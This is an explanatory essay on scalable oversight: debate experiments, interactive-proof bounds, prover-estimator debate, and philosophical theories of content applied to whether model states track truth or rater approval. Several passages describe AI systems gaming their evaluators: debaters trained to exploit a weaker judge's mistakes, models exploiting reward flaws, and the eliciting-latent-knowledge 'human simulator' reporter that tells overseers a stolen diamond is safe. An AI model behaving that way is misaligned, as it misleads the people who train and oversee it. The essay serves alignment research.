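| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

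Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The critic mainly stopped the first two judges from approving wrong answers. Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct answers when it judged alone, and the critic helped mainly by persuading it to accept them. In these three pairings, the gap between the true and false approval rates widened by roughly 25 to 37 points, which would make the judge's verdicts more useful for training.

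The team also reports that false approvals were 7.3 to 10.0 points lower with full debate than with consultancy in these three pairings, while false rejections hardly changed. Those figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, because a ten-point drop in the false approval rate would be too small to produce the reported gains.

In the pairings where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the criticism instead of just repeating it. For example, if a critic says a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with one. Among the correct verdicts the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checks in 67 to 82 per cent of those from consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those with a critic. Its critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so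 the judge had little to gain from the criticism.

The team acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish this rule. Neither condition was met in the two pairings where debate failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Debate worked in both puzzle pairings but only one of the three code pairings, so the type of task may matter too.

The gain from debate depended partly on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to distrust the answering model's defence and work through an example. When the team removed these and similar instructions for the first pairing, the judge did much better after consultancy, and the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The instructions seem to have led the judge to overrule correct answers when it was given only one side's argument.

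Argument after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Adding a second consultant didn't help either, so the benefit came from independent criticism rather than extra reading. A single critique may be enough for a developer who wants one verdict per answer.

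### Debate before human judges

People may use criticism differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and decided such flights weren't viable. The participants weren't specialists, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

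In the main debate experiment, 92 people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single copy that defended either the true statement or the false one. Afterwards everyone chose again.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
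| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right afterwards | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, and consultancy didn't raise it at all. The two methods corrected similar shares of the people who started out wrong, 35 per cent for debate and 41 per cent for consultancy. But 44 per cent of those who started out right switched to the false statement after consultancy, compared with 11 per cent after debate. Hearing the other side seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning the right answer. Consultancy also raised participants' confidence the most, so a developer couldn't have used rising confidence as a sign that the method was working.

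Because each person chose one of two statements, the accuracy figures also give the approval rates. Before the debate, people approved true statements 41 per cent of the time and false ones 59 per cent. Afterwards, they approved true statements 58 per cent of the time and false ones 42 per cent. If the same gap held for the individual questions, training on the verdicts from before the debate would have favoured false statements, and training on the later verdicts would have favoured true ones.

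The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. With only 92 people, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. As in earlier work, the consultant had to defend whichever statement it was assigned, which made consultancy look worse than it might if the model could give its own answer.

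Combining people's verdicts improved accuracy somewhat. When Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 43.1 per cent before the debate. Giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Model judges gained less. Of the eight models tested without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. Among judges instructed to start from a true or a false belief, GPT-4o improved by seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten, but most of the others barely changed.

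Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger model judges probably knew many of the facts already, while the human participants could get them only from the debate. So the human experiment resembles the earlier ones that hid a story from the judge. It doesn't show whether debate would help a chemist find a flaw in an argument they can already read in full.

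### How much a passed check proves

An objection lets a rater reject a wrong answer, but a rater also needs to know how much it means when an answer survives questioning. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate this for a person who questions a single model. Their method needs two numbers for each check:

- q is the largest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the model says.
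- c is the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets the claim through. A false claim then fails only if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes it, so

chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices, which are grids of numbers, gives a third. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the claim is false, the results differ at least half the time, so q is 50 per cent. If the person carries out the check correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most

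1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

Each pass therefore multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 per cent, the person needs enough passes to multiply the evidence by at least 20. Five passes fall just short, so the person needs six.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail through human error. If the model always answers adequately and the person is 90 per cent reliable, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of surviving all six rounds. With a person who is 99 per cent reliable, five rounds are enough, and the chance rises to at least 95 per cent. Making each check easier to do correctly can therefore help more than adding checks.

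This approach works poorly for some claims. A conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If only one requirement is broken, checking one at random finds it 1 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who is 90 per cent reliable would need 332 passed checks to reach the same 5 per cent limit. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

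The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary critiques, because nobody knows q for them. When a critic finds nothing wrong with a medical answer, that is good evidence for the answer only if the critic would probably have found an error had there been one. Following up a critic's suspicions while also making random checks preserves the guarantee, but only the random checks count towards it. The values of c are also assumptions, as no one has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

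The paper's simulations use ordinary questioning between models, without the formal checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and decided whether to accept them. On GPQA Diamond, it accepted 67 per cent of the right answers and 15 per cent of the wrong ones unchanged. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists in many fields, it accepted 25 per cent of the right answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. That difference could be chance, but Haiku's approval there was no sign that an answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same test, accepting 73 per cent of the right answers and 37 per cent of the wrong ones.

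### Arguments too tangled to refute

The main objection to debate is that a dishonest model may win with a flawed argument that is too long or tangled for its opponent to refute. Suppose it offers a proof with 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest opponent may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to find the false step. If it challenges a step at random, 99 times out of 100 the judge will see it object to a sound one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

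Dividing an argument among several people doesn't necessarily produce a reliable verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which one is false. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

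In the example, an honest estimator could give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the proof doesn't establish its conclusion even though nobody has found the error. A prover who also doesn't know where the error is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

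The reply creates a problem for honest provers. Raising the estimate for each step of a 100-step proof from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance that the whole proof holds from 37 to 90 per cent, and an estimator may be unable to tell 99 from 99.9 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such tiny differences. They prove that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Many long proofs and technical designs may not meet the assumption, because a single faulty step can ruin them.

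Jiang and colleagues change the models' incentives instead. Their two models try to find the point their disagreement depends on, and either can adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker model judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with standard debate. Much of this help doesn't depend on the judge's ability, because the judge is expected to accept any answer the two models agree on. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on whether they agree on the truth. The researchers also assume that the models reason honestly, so the objection about dishonest arguments still applies.

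### How much of the competence gap this closes

Help from a critic can make up for a moderate difference in ability. In the Qwen code experiment, the 35-billion-parameter judge scored 69 out of 100 after consultancy and 83 after debate. When the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the answers served as judge instead, it scored 81 after consultancy. Adding a critic therefore closed the whole gap between the two judges, but it raised the larger judge's own score only to 84.

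That result also suggests that the critic's own ability limits how much it can help a judge. Wherever debate worked, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of what the critic scored when classifying answers itself. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, so a judge who relied on it would miss those errors too. Since the critic was a copy of the answering model, the two may miss the same errors, just as the agent and specialists in the research-report audits left their shared mistakes uncorrected.

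The improvement is smaller for people. Carro and colleagues don't report how Claude Opus 4.5 scored on the questions by itself, but the stronger model judges got 85 to 93 per cent right before any debate. If Opus would have scored 90 per cent, debate closed about a third of the gap between people's initial 41 per cent and the model's score. These were short factual questions, and one side always defended the truth. The evidence is weaker still for much larger gaps between rater and model, where Engels and colleagues forecast that debate would do barely better than guessing.

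These experiments also used debaters that had not been trained to win. Training could make debaters better at finding errors or at exploiting the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that give some idea of both effects. In one, training with a weaker model as judge made answers to maths problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on an AI judge's ratings without debate.

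## What a model's states represent when approval and truth agree

With good critics and enough time, raters might one day approve every true answer in a batch and reject every false one. A model trained on their verdicts could learn to pick out either true answers or answers that raters accept, and it would earn the same rewards either way. The difference would matter on questions the raters can't judge.

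Before a language model writes a word, it computes thousands of numbers from the text so far. Suppose a pattern in those numbers, W, appears whenever a coding model is about to say that a program works. In training, W appeared only with programs that worked and that raters then approved. W might be about whether the program works or whether a rater will accept it. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about, and they were arguing over cases like this long before language models existed.

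### Flies, pellets and crumpled paper

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the difficulty well known as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a person who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Both cats and crumpled paper cause this person's state, so it would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and the person would have made no mistake. Most philosophers reject this conclusion because they think a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

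Teleological theories try to explain error through a state's history. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, which is usually whatever selection favoured it for. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a state can likewise keep its function when it fails to perform it.

Fodor objected in 1990 that a state's history doesn't settle what the state represents. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly in a pond but may be a pellet in a laboratory. If the small, dark, moving things around frogs were always flies while frogs evolved, natural selection favoured snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things equally. That history doesn't settle whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. W has the same kind of history, in which working programs correspond to flies and approved programs correspond to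 small, dark, moving things.

The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for effects that helped to preserve it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because only pumping kept animals alive, even though the two always occur together. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting small, dark things and swallowing food both helped frogs to survive. Likewise, if raters approve programs because they work, then working and being approved both helped to preserve W.

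### What the state is for

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw a problem in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can pull them upwards to their death. It is unclear whether they have then misjudged where the mud is or correctly detected the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a creature represents the more distant fact, such as where the mud is, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then its state can't have the function of indicating any fixed list of cues. By that standard, W is more plausibly about working programs if the model keeps learning to recognise new kinds of bug. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, which leaves a fixed list after all, and the same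 objection applies to a model because its training stops.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state means depends on the system that uses it. A frog's prey-catching system fed the frog only when food was there, so the state means food, and responding to the pellet is a mistake. For W, the result depends on whose benefit counts. A user who runs the program benefits only if it works. But training preserved W whenever a rater approved, so approval plays the role that food plays for the frog.

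On Karen Neander's theory, a state represents what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to it, and the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. She adds a test that rules out the light on the frog's retina as the content, because the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round.

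W can respond to the program's text but not to the rater's verdict, which comes after the answer. Suppose W weakens when a program has no instruction for an empty list. If training kept that sensitivity because such programs crash and raters saw them crash, there is good reason to say W represents whether programs work. That reason is missing if W instead responds to tidy comments and training kept that sensitivity because raters liked them. Neander proposed her test for perception, so applying it here extends it.

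All of this assumes that training can give a network's states their functions, as evolution did for states in frogs. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), Nicholas Shea's theory allows this because learning alone can give a state its function. Shea also requires that the system use the state because of the information it carries.

### Why the raters approved

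The argument that W represents approval starts from the fact that only raters' verdicts could change the network during training. Approving a broken program would have strengthened W, and rejecting a working one would have weakened it. On this argument, W represents approval because its function is to win approval.

But an explanation of why W survived can go beyond the raters' approval. Neander describes a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to richer pasture, which makes it healthier and more likely to breed. Each of these effects helped to preserve the gene. Similarly, W survived because raters approved the answers, and they approved because they had run the programs and seen them work. One program might have sorted names and another converted dates, and the raters might have tested them differently. Such varied programs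 all won approval because they worked, so on this argument W is for producing programs that work.

The argument for truth depends on the raters' reasons. Suppose one rater runs every program, while a second approves any program with tidy comments. In one batch, all the tidy programs happen to work and all the untidy ones fail, so both raters give the same verdicts. If a tidy program had been broken, the first rater would have rejected it and the second would have approved it. With the second rater, whether a program works no more explains W's survival than thumping explains the heart's. Yet this rater meets both the doctor's and the developer's standards on that batch, because those standards measure only how well verdicts match facts.

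The rejected answers also matter, because selection needs variation. If every program the model offered had worked, running them would not have changed any verdict, and even a perfectly careful rater's approval would not have selected for W tracking whether programs work.

 

When raters do check, the argument for truth seems stronger, but approval is still part of the explanation. Nicholas Agar suggested that the frog represents small, dark, moving food, which includes every property that helped. Similarly, W would represent "works, and a rater can see that it works". Philosophers haven't settled even the frog's case. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts since 1990 and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

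### Whether preference training ties a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference training can give a model's states content about the world. They start from an old puzzle in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things those words refer to. A model trained on text seems similarly confined to numbers that stand for words. They argue that linking those numbers to images wouldn't be enough, because it would only connect one representation to another.

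On their account, a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gave it the function of doing so. They think a language model can get the information from human writing, much as most people can think about enriched uranium without having been near any.

The function is harder to establish. A next-word prediction is correct if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. They argue that preference training adds a standard from outside language, because developers ask raters to reward truthfulness. By that standard, a false answer fails at one of the model's functions. The model needn't be accurate to represent facts, just as a nervous animal can represent predators while often being wrong about them.

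The weak step is between the raters' instructions and the reward, because asking raters to favor true answers changes nothing when they can't tell true from false. The reward model can also break the connection, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where it was never given the story.

In a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe states that persist through training because they help the model produce true answers. This version of the claim holds when raters check whether answers are true, but not when they approve answers for other reasons.

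Another objection is that raters already have minds. A theory of how content first arises can't rely on a selection process that involves thoughts about the world, and a rater's judgment is such a thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model depends on people, but say this explains how its states got their content and doesn't show that they have none. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) more cautiously holds that human practice remains the source of the model's connection to the world, and that the model's reference is at most derivative. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Whichever side is right, even derivative content has to be about something, so it is still an open question whether the model's states represent truth or approval.

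Wojcich Kryszak, commenting on the post, points out that engineers also tune simple controllers until they work, and that a person judges success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that comparison. They think neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and they don't claim that language models understand anything. They also say a model's states might have content that matches no human concept. W might then be about some unnamed property that accompanied both working programs and approval in training, rather than about either of them.

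### Two kinds of reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a practical version of the problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

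Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If someone steals the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If people label every training case correctly, the simulator and the translator give the same answers and get the same score. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher. For example, if they mislabel ten cases in 10,000, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 9,990.

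The example also shows that a developer may learn little from knowing a state's function. Suppose people labelled the training cases by checking the vault. If a state's function depends only on why training kept it, both reporters could have the function of reporting where the diamond is. The simulator would fail at this when the camera was wrong, as a diseased heart fails to pump. Neander's theory distinguishes the two more easily, because the translator responds to the predictor's information about the diamond and the simulator responds to the video. To predict a reporter's answer in a new case, a developer has to know which of these it uses.

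Rewarding the right kind of reporter directly is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator would ignore most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video, which would make its answers vary more without making them more honest.

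*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes a search for patterns inside a model that point to the truth even when the model's answer is false. Researchers read these patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. If people label the training examples, a pattern that matches every label may track human opinion rather than truth. To tell which it tracks, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the people labeling would get it wrong.

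### A program and a Roman battle

When raters can run code, facts about the code can cause their verdicts. If a program crashes on an empty list, the crash makes the rater reject it, and training weakens whatever led the model to call the program sound. But W's function can only be to track what the raters' tests detect. For example, Wen and colleagues' two-test reward could favour only states that helped programs pass those two tests.

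The validity of a formal proof's steps determines the checker's verdict, so truth and approval almost always agree. Fodor thought that selection couldn't distinguish being triangular from being three-sided, because every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles. Philosophers may care which of the two a state represents, but a developer needn't, since no figure will ever have one property without the other. A developer has almost as little reason to care whether a state represents a proof's validity or the checker's acceptance of it.

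Suppose raters with no reference books judge answers about the dates of Roman battles, and approve any answer that confidently gives an exact year. The model has learned its Roman history well, so every approved answer is true. But the raters would also have approved a date that was ten years off, so their verdicts did not give any of the model's states the function of getting the year right.

The model may still have states about the battle. Historians wrote much of the text it learned from, and Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that learning to predict text can be enough to give a model states about its subject in some domains, such as board games with fixed rules. A human simulator also needs plenty of accurate information. But the raters' approval shaped the model's choice of what to say, and the function of the states behind that choice is to make its answers sound exact.

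If one rater in 20 looked up the date, a wrong year would win approval 95 per cent of the time instead of always, so truth would begin to affect approval. On Millikan's theory, that might be enough for one of the model's states to be about the date, since a state has to match the facts only often enough for those matches to explain why it survived.
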